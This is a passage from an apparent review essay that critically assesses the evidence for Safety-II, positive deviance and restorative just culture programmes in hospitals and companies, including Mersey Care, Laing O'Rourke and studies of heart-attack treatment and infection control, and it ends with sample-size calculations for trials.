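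A report of a quiet afternoon with well-organised breaks gives a manager nothing to use, but some discussions of success went deeper, usually when something had been difficult. When a very sick baby needed much of the staff, one nurse asked how the others had managed to look after the rest of the patients. A parent had taken on more of the care than planned, and a colleague had come over from the general children's ward. A manager could use that information, for example by arranging to call for that colleague sooner.

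Wahl and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to how the unit ran the meetings. Meetings went better when the person in charge understood the theory and could ask good follow-up questions, when doctors attended and when managers took an interest. New staff found it hard to speak in front of experienced colleagues. Problems that needed a decision from someone absent kept coming up without being resolved. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a scheme works only with a skilled leader, supportive managers and an open atmosphere, a unit that has all three may already be learning well without it.

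### Surgeons who discuss every patient

Surgeons have a stronger tradition of discussing their work. Many departments hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors review deaths and serious complications. *Taking Morbidity and Mortality Conferences to a Next Level* (Verhagen, de Vos and Hamming, 2020) describes a different version at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. Each surgical team meets for an hour a week to discuss every patient who went home the week before, about ten people, and the operations planned for the following week.

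This format avoids part of the problem seen in the Swedish study, because the team can compare its own patients and nobody has to think of a success. In one meeting, surgeons discussed two people who had had the same operation on the main artery to the legs. One went home after seven days, and the other stayed for 21 with heart failure and an infected wound. In another, they reviewed an older patient at high risk of delirium who recovered without developing it after they brought in a specialist early. A traditional conference would never have discussed that case. It proves little by itself, since the patient might have avoided delirium anyway, but over a year a team would see enough similar patients to notice a pattern.

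Verhagen, de Vos and Hamming evaluated the meetings by having one observer sit in on 35 of them and by running a survey, which 38 members of staff answered. They did not measure complications or deaths, and wrote that it is considered impossible to isolate such a meeting's effect on these outcomes. That is too pessimistic, because a hospital could introduce the meeting in one surgical service at a time, in random order, and compare outcomes between the services that had started and those still waiting.

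The choice of outcome would need care, however. In a later study, *Surgical team dynamics in a reflective team meeting* (2023), Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues interviewed ten members of the vascular surgery team, who said that the weekly review had made their records of complications more complete. If so, the recorded number of complications would go up even if patients were doing better. Deaths and repeat operations would be safer to count because they are harder to overlook.

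The ten people interviewed believed that the meetings had brought the team closer together and made it quicker to act. One surgeon said that a project to test daily how fast blood clotted in patients on blood-thinning drugs caught problems earlier. But the researchers chose only people who attended at least twice a month, and those who had stopped coming might have disagreed.

### Asking students how they recovered

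A Swedish study of students suggests that the wording of the question makes a difference. Amorøe, Rystedt and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience-focused debriefing*, worked with nine experienced teachers in Gothenburg on a course where final-year medical and nursing students treat a simulated emergency together and then discuss it. Over a series of courses in 2017 and 2018, the teachers tried 22 ways of leading that discussion and watched recordings of themselves. They kept 17, two of them only for when time allowed.

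One of the five they dropped was asking students what they had done well, even though it seems like the obvious Safety-II question. Students became uncomfortable, compared themselves with the official guidelines and could think only of where they had fallen short. They found it easier to say what they had contributed. The teachers' most important finding was that it helped to ask students first what had been challenging, and then how they had dealt with it. Students who had lost control of a situation and regained it often did not realise they had done anything skilful.

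This fits the better discussions in the neonatal unit, which also began with a difficulty. It suggests that people learn more from a recovery than from an uneventful success, which would narrow the claim that ordinary work offers thousands of lessons for every one from failure. The study supports that idea only weakly, because the judgements came from nine teachers who volunteered out of 20 invited, and nobody asked the students. Amorøe and colleagues left to later research whether students who have had such discussions work better as a team.

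## Positive deviance: learning from the best-performing wards and hospitals

The students, surgeons and nurses in these studies looked for lessons in their own work or that of close colleagues. Researchers who use positive deviance search more widely for people, wards or hospitals that do unusually well with ordinary resources. They then work out what these high performers do differently and encourage others to copy it.

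The best-known example comes from Vietnamese villages in the 1990s, where the charity Save the Children looked for families whose young children were thriving while many others were malnourished. Some mothers in these families were adding tiny shrimps from the rice paddies to their children's food, although most families thought shrimps unsuitable for young children. The charity taught this and other habits, such as hygienic food preparation, to more families. Severe malnutrition among children under three fell by 74 percent, according to *The Positive Deviance Approach* (Baxter and Lawton, 2022).

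Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2009), in *Research in action*, adapted the method for hospitals and divided it into four steps:

1. **Find the top performers.** Researchers rank hospitals on a measure that many of them already record.
2. **Study how they succeed.** Researchers visit the best ones, interview staff and form hypotheses about which practices matter.
3. **Test the hypotheses.** In a larger, representative sample, they check whether hospitals with those practices do better.
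4. **Spread what works.** They promote the practices together with professional bodies and the hospitals that might adopt them.

Positive deviance and Safety-II both involve learning from what goes right and from work-as-done. But Baxter and Lawton point out that users of positive deviance study extreme performers instead of everyday work, and assume that particular behaviours cause those performers' success. Baxter and Lawton call the method "akin to a Safety I approach" because its users look for causes, although they want to spread those causes rather than remove them. Birkeli and colleagues also treated it as a separate method when they left it out of their 2025 review. Good results from positive deviance would therefore support the idea of learning from success, but not the claim that everyday work is the best thing to study.

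### Most projects stop before the test

In *What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations?*, Baxter, Taylor and colleagues (2016) reviewed 37 papers from 22 projects. Most papers covered only the first two of the method's four steps, and none covered all four. The reviewers counted six papers that tested a hypothesis and six that spread a practice, although their table marks seven for each. Only one paper, on deaths from heart attacks, tested its hypotheses in a larger and more representative sample.

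The papers scored an average of 23 percent for quality, and they were too varied for the reviewers to calculate an effect. In seven projects, researchers studied only the top performers, but a practice that all the best wards share, such as a morning meeting, means little if the other wards do it too. In another study, researchers classed 40 percent of their sample as positive deviants, which is a large share to call exceptional.

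In primary care, O'Malley, O'Connor and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review of the use of positive deviance approaches*, found 27 studies, again mostly of the first two steps. From these they collected 268 factors that characterise exceptional care. A family doctor could not adopt all 268, and cannot tell which ones matter without the third step.

Kassie, Eakin and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *The use of positive deviance approach to improve health service delivery*. Of the 125 articles they reviewed, 44 percent were qualitative and 13 percent compared results before and after an intervention. In one of the larger evaluations they describe, a programme to improve primary care in the Ohio county that contains Cleveland was followed by 106 fewer hospital admissions per 100,000 adults for conditions such as diabetes and heart failure in 2009–11 than in comparison counties.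 But Kassie and colleagues list this evaluation among the studies with unclear criteria for choosing top performers, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to positive deviance.

### When the best ward is the luckiest

Choosing top performers is hard because a ranking based on few events partly measures luck. Suppose a hospital group has 20 equally safe wards, and each can expect four serious falls a year. By chance alone, about two wards will record no more than one fall in a given year, and about one will record eight or more. Researchers who visit the "best" ward will find something to admire, perhaps a popular manager or an extra ward round. If the ward with eight falls then copies the extra round, its falls will probably drop towards four even if the round has no effect, and people will credit the round for the improvement.

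Wards do differ in safety, but a ranking exaggerates the differences. Suppose the wards' true rates average four falls a year, with a standard deviation (and so a variance) of 1. For rare, independent events, the variance due to chance is about equal to the average count, here 4. Only 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, of a ward's lead over the average is then likely to be real. A ward with one fall this year is three below average, so its expected count next year is 4 − (0.2 × 3) = 3.4 falls.

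Five years of data would help a lot. The average count would be 20, with a variance of 25 from true differences between wards and 20 from chance, so about 56 percent (25/45) of a ward's lead would be real.

Baxter and Lawton recommend looking for performance that lasts and using control charts, which show how much variation to expect from chance. They also warn that a ward may do well because its patients are less ill or its funding is better. In their own work on wards for older people, they compared four top wards with four that were merely above average. This comparison is demanding because a practice found on both kinds of ward cannot explain why the top ones did better.

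The worst performers can also be partly unlucky. *Impact of the Italian Healthcare Outcomes Program* covers 288 hospitals that had unusually high death rates for at least one condition in 2016. By 2021, those rates had fallen below the national average at 27 percent of the hospitals. Some had probably improved, but others may just have had a bad year in 2016.

### An Italian comparison without a test

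The Italian maternity study in Birkeli's review, for example, stopped after the second step. In *Learning from Excellence to Improve Healthcare Services*, Borghini, Corazza and Nuti (2021) scored 42 areas from 0 to 5 using 15 indicators, including caesarean sections, vaccination and children's hospital admissions. Scores ranged from 1.46 to 3.43. The seven areas that scored above 3 counted as top performers, including one with 3.01.

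Many of the indicators cover common events, so luck affects these scores less than it would affect a ranking of serious falls. But the researchers used a single round of scores and wrote that they would need trends over time to confirm the findings. The area scores also hid large differences within areas. One top area included a hospital trust that scored 3.61 and another that scored 2.88.

The researchers then held three-hour workshops in four of the seven areas, where staff presented their work. They left out Venice, which ranked second, because its geography made it hard to compare with other areas. Staff credited communication, trust and shared goals, but also centralised management, clear roles and common protocols, which sound more like Safety-I. The researchers held no workshops in low-scoring areas, where staff might have described their work in much the same way.

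Borghini and colleagues published the lessons in a short book and presented it to managers from the other areas. They did not measure whether anyone copied the top performers or whether mothers and children benefited, and they acknowledged that the study may have "mainly a narrative value".

### Faster treatment for heart attacks

Bradley and colleagues followed all four steps in their own project on heart attacks. When a clot blocks an artery to the heart, doctors can reopen it by threading in a small balloon. Under American guidelines, this should happen within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival, but in 2005 only about half of patients were treated in time. That share had barely changed for several years.

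From a national registry, the researchers found about 35 hospitals with a median time of 90 minutes or less over their last 50 cases. They ranked these by improvement over four years, then visited 11 of the most improved and interviewed 122 staff there. The median of 50 cases protects fairly well against luck because every patient provides a measurement, whereas most patients on a ward never have a serious fall.

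The third step was a stronger safeguard. The team surveyed a random sample of 365 hospitals and compared their practices with their treatment times. If a practice had been common at the 11 hospitals only by coincidence, it would be unlikely to predict faster treatment in the larger sample. Allowing for the other practices, hospitals were faster if they did the following:

- let emergency doctors call in the treatment team without waiting for a cardiologist (8 minutes faster)
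- called the whole team with a single phone call (14 minutes)
- called the team while the patient was still in the ambulance, based on a heart tracing (15 minutes)
- expected the team to arrive within 20 to 30 minutes of the call (16 minutes)
- gave staff prompt feedback on their times (9 minutes)

According to Baxter and Lawton, the survey covered 28 practices. If none had mattered, one or two would still have passed the usual significance test by chance, so five is a respectable result. The finding is still a correlation, and well-run hospitals may have adopted these practices but also been faster for other reasons. But it is easy to see how calling the team earlier would save time.

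The American College of Cardiology then led a campaign to spread the practices, and about 1,000 of the 1,400 hospitals that performed the procedure joined. By 2008, about 75 percent of patients were treated within 90 minutes. Hospitals in the campaign did significantly better than those outside it, according to unpublished data, but they had volunteered to join. Over the same period, the government's Medicare programme began to publish hospitals' results and pay modest bonuses for meeting targets. The campaign probably helped, but its share of the 25-point rise is unknown.

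The 90-minute target is a process measure. Baxter and colleagues write that the improvement increased survival, but Bradley and colleagues give no figures on deaths. Prompt treatment predicts survival, so a benefit is likely, though its size is unknown.

The team later studied heart attack deaths directly. It examined hospitals that had ranked in the top or bottom 5 percent for these deaths over two years, then surveyed 533 hospitals. Thirty-day death rates were 0.70 percentage points lower where hospital and ambulance staff met monthly to review cases, and 0.84 points lower where clinicians were encouraged to solve problems creatively. Kassie and colleagues write that these practices "resulted in" lower mortality, but a survey cannot establish that the practices caused the difference.

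This is some of the best evidence that hospitals can learn from success, but it differs from what Safety-II's supporters propose. The researchers needed the slower hospitals as much as the fast ones, because only a comparison could show which practices mattered. Most of the practices they recommended for faster treatment were standard procedures that any hospital could write down.

### Hand hygiene in São Paulo

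Staff can also use positive deviance within a single ward, by learning from colleagues. Marra, Guastelli and colleagues tried this in *Positive deviance* (2010), in two 20-bed units at a private hospital in São Paulo. The units treated patients who needed more care than an ordinary ward provides but less than intensive care. After three months of baseline measurement, the researchers introduced positive deviance in the east unit for three months, and then in both units.

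Nurse managers picked out staff who cleaned their hands reliably. These staff led meetings twice a month, where colleagues discussed obstacles, made videos and looked at infection rates. Staff also chose to compare individuals' performance across shifts, so the scheme included feedback and competition as well as role models. Electronic counters on the dispensers recorded each use of hand gel.

During the second three months, staff used gel 62 times per patient per day in the east unit and 34 times in the west unit. The east unit had 6.5 infections per 1,000 patient-days and the west unit had 12.7 (p = .04). If every bed was full, those rates correspond to about 12 and 23 infections, so two or three fewer in the west unit would have made the difference non-significant.

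Rupp and Kalil (2010) noted in a published letter, *Positive Deviance and Hand Hygiene*, that gel use in the east unit had risen only from 47 to about 60 times a day. Much of the gap between the units arose because staff in the west unit had begun to use less gel. When the west unit got the scheme too, its gel use only returned to the original level. The comparison overstates the scheme's effect if whatever reduced gel use was confined to the west unit, but if it affected both units, the scheme deserves credit for preventing a fall in the east.

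Rupp and Kalil also pointed out that infections linked to devices such as catheters had not clearly changed, and that antibiotic use in the east unit had risen by 52 percent, which is odd if infections were falling. Marra and two colleagues replied that the units should be compared with each other over the same period, and that the fall included infections unrelated to devices. They added that staff in each unit were still using gel about 40,000 times a month in 2009. If every bed was full, that is more than 60 times per patient per day, so the increase in gel use seems to have lasted, though the effect on infections is less certain.

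Other infection projects had weaker designs. *Using positive deviance (PD) to reduce antibiotic resistant organisms* (Reason, Rykert and Gardam, 2011) reports results from five Canadian hospital sites. Resistant infections fell by 25, 41 and 64 percent at three sites, stayed the same at the fourth and rose sharply at the fifth because of an outbreak. The swings were large and there were no comparison sites, so it is hard to tell the scheme's effect from ordinary fluctuation.

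### A randomised study in Dallas

Sreeramoju, Dura and colleagues (2018), in *Using a Positive Deviance Approach to Influence the Culture of Patient Safety*, randomly assigned three of six medical wards at a large public hospital in Dallas to positive deviance for nine months, then followed all six for another nine months. They talked with 110 staff about what made it hard to prevent infections and who managed it anyway. Staff named 12 role models and suggested more than 210 ideas, such as colour-coding drip tubes by the day they needed changing.

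The researchers counted four kinds of infection, including pneumonia and *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection. The table shows the sum of the rates they published for each kind.

| Infections per 1,000 patient-days | Positive deviance wards | Other wards |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before | 4.69 | 4.50 |
| Nine months of the scheme | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Nine months afterwards | 2.25 | 3.14 |

Infections fell by half in the positive deviance wards and by nearly a third in the other wards. The whole hospital was running an aggressive hand hygiene campaign under an agreement with federal regulators, and Sreeramoju and colleagues credit it with much of the improvement in both groups. A before-and-after study of the positive deviance wards alone would have made the intervention look very successful.

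Infections fell from 4.69 to 2.25 per 1,000 patient-days in the positive deviance wards and from 4.50 to 3.14 in the other wards, an extra fall of 1.08 with positive deviance. This extra fall appeared only after the scheme had ended, and three-quarters of it came from *Clostridium difficile*. In the researchers' own analysis, which smoothed out monthly fluctuations, rates fell from 5.0 to 2.1 with positive deviance and from 4.8 to 2.8 without it, and the difference was not significant. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the effect between a 60 percent reduction and a 25 percent increase. The scheme may have helped, perhaps slowly, but the study was too small to tell.

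The only significant difference was in safety culture (p = .005). The share of positive answers stayed at about 69 percent in the positive deviance wards and fell from 79 to 75 percent in the others. However, the response rate in the other wards rose from 32 percent in the first survey to 70 percent in the last. If the staff who answered the first survey were more positive than their colleagues, the score would have dropped as more people answered, even if nobody had changed their mind.

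The p-value also makes the evidence from six wards look stronger than it is. There are only 20 ways to choose three wards out of six, so even if all three chosen wards had done better than all three others, chance would produce a separation that complete, in one direction or the other, 10 percent of the time.

Later reviewers can easily misreport such a result as a success. Kassie and colleagues list a fall in infections from 4.8 to 2.8 per 1,000 patient-days among the achievements of positive deviance, but those figures come from the Dallas wards that did not use it.

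## Organisation-wide programmes in companies and the NHS

The Dallas researchers could compare three wards with three others in the same hospital. But when a company or hospital trust changes its approach everywhere at once, it has no unchanged wards or sites to compare with. Often only the people who made the change report the results.

Mersey Care, an NHS trust in the Liverpool area, has one of the best-documented programmes of this kind. The trust provides mental health and community services, including high-security psychiatric care. In 2016 it introduced restorative just culture, an approach to incidents that Sidney Dekker promotes. After an incident, a manager asks who is hurt, what they need and who has an obligation to meet that need. The people hurt may include the nurse who made the mistake. The more usual, retributive approach is to ask which rule someone broke, how bad the breach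 was and what penalty it deserves.

Restorative just culture starts with something that went wrong, so it is not strictly Safety-II. But like Safety Differently, it treats staff as a source of knowledge, and its supporters argue that people who fear punishment will not share what they know.

### Fewer suspensions at Mersey Care

Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019) describe the programme in *Restorative Just Culture*. In 2014 Mersey Care had a notably high number of disciplinary cases, and managers first tried to make the disciplinary process better and faster. When that didn't help, the trust spent 18 months changing what happened after an incident:

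- Managers stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat.
- They held conversations with everyone affected, where they had previously investigated supposed offenders.
- They removed judgemental language from personnel policies and incident reviews.
- They reviewed incidents within 72 hours (previously five working days) and offered more counselling.
- Volunteers trained as "ambassadors" for the new approach, and a website let staff share successes, mistakes and thanks.

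Disciplinary and suspension cases in the trust's two operational units fell from 66 before the change to 37 after it. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, although some of it may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad period. But the trust had ordered a freeze on suspensions, so the fall mainly shows that managers followed the order, and it doesn't show that patients were safer. The freeze still matters to the people who would otherwise have been suspended, who saw suspension as a punishment even though the trust called it neutral.

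The other figures are harder to interpret. Staff reported between 7 and 18 percent more adverse events each year from 2014 to 2017. Kaur and colleagues assumed that the true number had not changed and took the increase as a sign of openness, but the period starts well before the programme did. Staff turnover also began to fall in early 2015, a year too soon for the programme to explain it. Requests for counselling rose from 283 a year to 378, which could mean that staff felt freer to ask for help, that they had seen the trust's new advertisements for the service, or that more of them were in distress.

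Sickness absence improved by 0.5 percentage points at first and by 1 point in 2017. These figures seem to be measured against the earlier upward trend, since the paper's abstract describes a slower rise rather than a fall. If so, the size of the effect depends on assuming that absence would have kept rising at the old rate.

Kaur and colleagues report no measure of harm to patients. A mental health trust could have used assaults or self-harm, for example.

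### The £2.5 million saving

The programme's best-known result is an estimated saving of £2.5 million, or about 1 percent of the trust's costs. Kaur and colleagues estimated that salary costs fell by £4 million a year and that legal and termination costs fell by about £1 million. They attributed half of this £5 million to the programme and half to unrelated causes. They called the split conservative but gave no calculation to support it.

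The table shows the trust's costs in millions of pounds, after corrections for inflation, acquisitions and a one-off accounting charge.

| | 2014/15 | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 157 | 157 | 143 | 154 |
| All operating costs | 212 | 220 | 218 | 216 |

The £4 million figure appears to be wrong. Salaries averaged £157 million in the first two years and a little over £148 million in the next two, a difference of nearly £9 million a year. Kaur and colleagues seem to have treated this as a two-year total and halved it. The corrected saving is larger, but the rest of the table weakens the case for the programme. Most of the fall occurred in 2016/17, and a year later salaries were back to within £3 million of their old level, although the new culture should have been better established by then. Total costs averaged £216 million before the change and £217 million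 after it, so the trust must have spent the salary savings on something else. The salary figures cover only basic pay, so a trust could also appear to save money by leaving posts empty and hiring agency nurses.

The savings with a clear link to the programme are much smaller. Fewer paid suspensions saved about £50,000 a year. Kaur and colleagues put the saving on sick leave at £110,000, but sickness costs fell by only £19,000 in 2017/18. Most of the claimed saving is the absence of another rise like the £87,000 one in 2015/16. Together, the £50,000 and £110,000 come to 4 percent of the £4 million. Reductions of about £700,000 in termination costs and £270,000 in legal costs are also plausible results of fewer disciplinary cases. But the legal figure includes all the trust's solicitors' fees and compares only two years, so one expensive case could account for the drop.

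The evaluators had close ties to the programme. Three of the five authors, including Dekker, were affiliated with Art of Work, a consultancy that ran workshops on Safety Differently for companies. The other two worked for Mersey Care. One of them, Amanda Oates, was its executive director of workforce, and the evaluators interviewed the holder of that post. According to the paper, the researchers had no role in implementing the programme. But NHS England's *Just and learning culture central to improving care*, a case study written while the evaluation was in preparation, describes the evaluation's purpose as highlighting "the economic case for just culture".

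The researchers spent nine days at the trust and interviewed executives, managers and the chair of the staff representatives, but not front-line staff. The many benefits they list, including higher morale and more trust, therefore reflect how people in senior posts thought staff felt. NHS England is less enthusiastic on this point, noting that some parts of the trust had embraced the idea more than others.

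### Later claims and independent evidence

Northumbria University's later announcement, *Transformative learning programme to improve workplace wellbeing and cut business costs* (2020), makes larger claims about Mersey Care. It reports that disciplinary investigations had fallen by 85 percent and suspensions by 95 percent, while the workforce had grown by 135 percent. If those figures cover the whole trust, investigations per employee fell by about 94 percent. But the announcement advertises a course that the university and the trust ran together.

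The trust's growth also changed the makeup of its workforce. NHS North West Leadership Academy's *Sustaining cultural improvement through change* reports that the trust grew from 3,000 to 11,000 staff between 2016 and 2021, mostly through acquisitions. If staff in community clinics face fewer disciplinary cases than staff on high-security wards, the rate per employee would have fallen even without a change in culture.

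According to Mersey Care's *Restorative just culture*, England's health care regulator called the programme "outstanding practice" in 2019. This is an inspector's opinion, not a measured effect. In NHS England's *Sharing good practice Mersey Care* (2019), the trust reports better staff survey results every year, particularly on safety. Every NHS trust takes part in that survey, so researchers could easily compare Mersey Care's trend with those of similar trusts.

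Other employers have also reduced disciplinary action. *The last resort* (2024) describes a Welsh health board that did so by reserving formal investigations for serious misconduct. A mental health trust in Cornwall started a restorative programme in 2019. The Royal College of Nursing article *Breaking the mould restorative culture* contrasts 24 suspensions in the trust's worst year with none in progress in October 2021. This compares a yearly total with a count at one point in time. If each suspension lasted two months, only about four would have been in progress at a time even in the worst year. Dismissals fell from 21 in 2018 to none in 2020, which is a fairer comparison, though the pandemic may have contributed.

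An Australian study, *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences and quality* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022), came closer to measuring safety. "Second victims" are staff who suffer after involvement in an incident. The study compared a mental health service on the Gold Coast before and after it introduced a new response to incidents. The researchers, who included Dekker, reported that the service involved more of the people affected, treated staff better and produced better recommendations. Better recommendations could make patients safer, but only if the service carries them out and they work.

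The best independent evidence is *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 44 quantitative studies published since January 2021. It covers both just culture and other kinds of support for staff. Supportive responses were generally associated with less distress and better recovery, but most studies surveyed staff only once, so less distressed staff may have remembered their managers more kindly. Forty studies measured distress or recovery. Only five measured other safety-related outcomes, and none followed staff over time to see whether better treatment led them to report more incidents or speak up, a link that Mersey Care's argument for better safety depends on.

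Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in a paper also called *Restorative Just Culture*, acknowledge the "tiny number of documented cases" in health care. They cite one study that found an increase in safety, but also a review that found little empirical evidence for just culture. By contrast, an article published by NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, describes restorative culture and related ideas as "proven to improve outcomes for patients", a claim the Mersey Care evaluation does not support.

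### Laing O'Rourke and the missing injury figures

Construction companies have counted injuries for decades, so they should find it easier to show results. Laing O'Rourke, a large British contractor, adopted Safety Differently in Australia and then brought it to Europe in about 2016. John Green, the safety director who led the change, described it to Knutt in *Is it time to embrace 'Safety Differently'?*. Head office used to set the methods for high-risk tasks, but site teams now help devise them. Managers examine successes instead of failures, and the company expects them to spend a fifth of their available time talking with their teams. Green calculated that outside laws and codes accounted for only 30 percent of the company's safety bureaucracy and the company had added the rest.

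*Taking Safety Differently to the next level* (Beach, 2017) describes a manager who saw a dump truck doing 30 miles an hour in a 20 zone. When he later met the driver, who expected a telling-off, he asked whether the limit should be 30. Asking might well reveal that the limit is unrealistic, but the driver is not the person most at risk from the truck, and years of driving at 30 without an accident would not show that 30 is safe. Beach, a trainer hired by the company, reports no injury figures.

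In Laing O'Rourke's Australian business, accidents fell by 77 percent, from 3 to 0.7 per 100,000 hours worked. The trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling attributes the fall to leadership engagement, technical controls, better equipment and better training, all brought over from Europe. The company turned to Safety Differently only after the rate had stopped improving, and Knutt gives the same order of events. If anything, the fall is evidence for conventional safety management. Laing O'Rourke has apparently published no comparison of injuries before and after the switch.

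Part of the difficulty is that the company had changed its goal to preventing deaths. It argued that twisted ankles do not predict who will fall from a height. The construction union UCATT objected that small injuries can cost workers pay and cause them stress (Prior, 2016, *O'Rourke defends safety policy from union attack*). Minor injuries may be a poor guide to fatal ones and still be worth preventing. But deaths are too rare for one company to measure progress by. Laing O'Rourke's European business had three in 18 months, or two a year. If a new approach halved that rate, the company would need more than 20 years of records from before the change, and as many from after it, to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

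### Other companies' results

In *Ideology versus pragmatism in occupational safety and health*, the safety consultant Dominic Cooper (2021) collected injury rates from the annual responsibility reports of construction, oil and gas, and shipping companies known to have adopted Safety Differently. Cooper converted the rates to a common scale and combined them. The combined rate did not change significantly from 2014 to 2020.

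This is some evidence against large benefits, but Cooper does not name the companies, say how many there were or state when each one adopted the approach. Without those dates, readers cannot compare the years before and after the change. At Laing O'Rourke the rate had levelled off before the switch, so a flat rate afterwards would mean that safety had neither improved nor worsened. A supporter could call that a success if the company had less paperwork. Cooper also runs a firm that sells behavioural safety, a rival method in which colleagues observe one another's work and give feedback. The article compares the adopters' average with a single chemical plant where behavioural safety had gone well. Cooper also wrote *The Emperor has no clothes*, so the two critiques are not independent.

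There is even less evidence for other well-known programmes. A web search found no published results for Safety Differently at Origin Energy, an Australian gas and electricity company. According to NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme, Origin offered each employee up to $1,000 in shares in the 2014 financial year if staff together recorded 45,000 safety observations. They recorded 70,688. Setting a target for observations and paying people to meet it is a conventional method, so any change in injuries that year would be weak evidence about the effect of Safety Differently.

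Human and Organizational Performance, a similar programme popular in American industry, has five principles. Bolt, an executive at a Texas construction company, listed them in December 2025: error is normal, blame fixes nothing, context drives behavior, learning is vital and response matters. A search found no study of whether companies that adopt these principles have fewer injuries.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a European airline whose crews can ask to watch a reconstruction of a puzzling flight, with instrument data, on the understanding that no disciplinary investigation will follow. They used the case to study what makes people willing to speak openly, not whether the airline had fewer incidents.

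Consultancies often fill this gap with case studies. In a typical one, Work Safety Hub describes its work for Bob Jane T-Marts, an Australian chain of more than 130 tyre shops where injuries had been rising. The aim was to "reduce injury frequency rate". The consultancy spent three weeks on a review, eight on designing a new system and 12 months helping to introduce it. The listed results include leaders' engagement, a simpler system and less box-ticking, but no injury rate, so a reader can't tell whether injuries fell. The closest evidence is a comment from the chain's national risk manager, who had helped bring in the consultancy, that it had "reduced operational disruptions related to safety incidents".

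*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) compares lost-time injury rates at firms that joined a conventional safety programme in Ontario with those at similar firms that did not. Researchers could properly evaluate Safety Differently in the same way if enough companies disclosed when they adopted it.

### Safety-II in national policy

The Netherlands and England adopted Safety-II without waiting for such evidence. Leistikow and Bal (2020), in *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple*, report that Dutch federations of hospitals, health professionals and patients made Safety-II one of three pillars of a national safety strategy. England's NHS Patient Safety Strategy, published in July 2019, also aimed to embed Safety-II principles. Leistikow worked for the Dutch health inspectorate. He and Bal describe Safety-II as a complement to Safety-I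 and doubt that regulation could ever rest on Safety-II alone.

One reason is that families want to know why someone died. Leistikow and Bal give the example of a patient who dies because a doctor ordered an ultrasound scan and nobody carried it out. A Safety-I investigator asks why the scan didn't happen, while a Safety-II investigator asks why such scans usually happen. The second question could reveal, for instance, that a particular clerk chases up missing scans and was on leave that week. But a hospital that answered only the second question would seem to be avoiding responsibility.

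Regulators also need a way to check that things are going right. The Dutch inspectorate let organisations that care for disabled people replace fixed indicators with an annual report in any format. Several of these organisations then began to write guidelines for the reports. Leistikow and Bal also count national registries of surgical results as a move towards Safety-II, although these record complications and deaths, as Safety-I would. Such a broad definition would make it hard to tell which improvements in Dutch hospitals were due to Safety-II. Leistikow and Bal give no harm outcomes for either country's strategy.

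England changed its rules for investigating incidents through the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), published in 2022. Under the old rules, hospitals had to investigate every serious incident, normally by root cause analysis and within 60 working days. Under PSIRF, each trust plans which kinds of incident to examine in depth, based on what it expects to learn, although some events still require an investigation. Only part of the framework comes from Safety-II:

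| What PSIRF asks trusts to do | Where the idea belongs |
|---|---|
| Examine tasks, equipment, staffing and surroundings, not just individual error | Ordinary systems-based investigation |
| Observe or walk through a task to see how staff normally do it | Safety-II (work-as-done) |
| Choose what to study by what it can teach, not only by how severe the harm was | Partly Safety-II |
| Involve and support the patients, families and staff affected | Close to restorative just culture |

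Work under PSIRF still starts with an incident in most cases, and a trust could follow the framework fully without ever studying a day on which nothing went wrong. Mersey Care says its second PSIRF plan, which runs to 2027, draws on "incidents and other data" as well as colleagues' insights.

Web searches found no figures on whether PSIRF has changed the amount of harm, though evaluations may exist. DHSC's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape*, published in 2025, was meant to look for overlaps and gaps among six national bodies, not to measure PSIRF's effect on harm. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because most trusts switched to PSIRF at about the same time and the NHS replaced its national incident-reporting system during the same period. The best option may be to compare death rates at the small group of trusts that tried an early version from 2020 with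 those at trusts that switched later. This would work only if death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

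## Why cause and effect are hard to establish

National reforms such as PSIRF leave researchers without a good comparison group. Even with one, researchers face several obstacles that recur in hospitals, supermarkets and building sites. Supporters of Safety-II also object that it shouldn't be judged by counting harm.

### How many wards or stores a study needs

Serious harm is rare in any one workplace, which limited what the Woolworths trial could find with ten stores in each group. Suppose that a hospital ward has two serious falls a year and that a new scheme would prevent 30 percent of them, leaving 1.4. Researchers want an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold. If falls occur independently and the wards are otherwise equally safe, the number of ward-years they need in each group is

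n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₀ + λ₁) / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

Here λ₀ is the yearly rate without the scheme and λ₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, a trial in Ethiopia, also uses this standard formula.

| Harmful events per ward per year | Reduction | Calculation | Ward-years in each group |
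|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1.4 | 30% | 7.84 × 3.4 / 0.36 | about 74 |
| 10 → 7 | 30% | 7.84 × 17 / 9 | about 15 |
| 2 → 1 | 50% | 7.84 × 3 / 1 | about 24 |
| 2 → 1.7 | 15% | 7.84 × 3.7 / 0.09 | about 322 |

Seventy-four ward-years could mean 74 wards for one year or 37 wards for two. With ten wards in each group for a year, and two falls per ward, researchers could reliably detect only a drop of about 70 percent or more, which few safety programmes are likely to achieve.

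The real requirement is higher because some wards are safer than others. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula that allows for this. The number of wards in each group is

c = 1 + 7.84 × [(λ₀ + λ₁) / y + k² (λ₀² + λ₁²)] / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

where y is the number of years researchers follow each ward, and k is the standard deviation of the wards' true rates divided by their average. If k is 0.25, the researchers need about 83 wards in each group for a year at two events per ward, and about 24 at ten.

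Only the first term in the square brackets shrinks as the study gets longer. With k at 0.25, researchers would need about ten wards in each group however long the study ran. They can use fewer if they also measure each ward before the scheme starts, since this removes lasting differences between wards from the comparison.

### The trouble with injury rates

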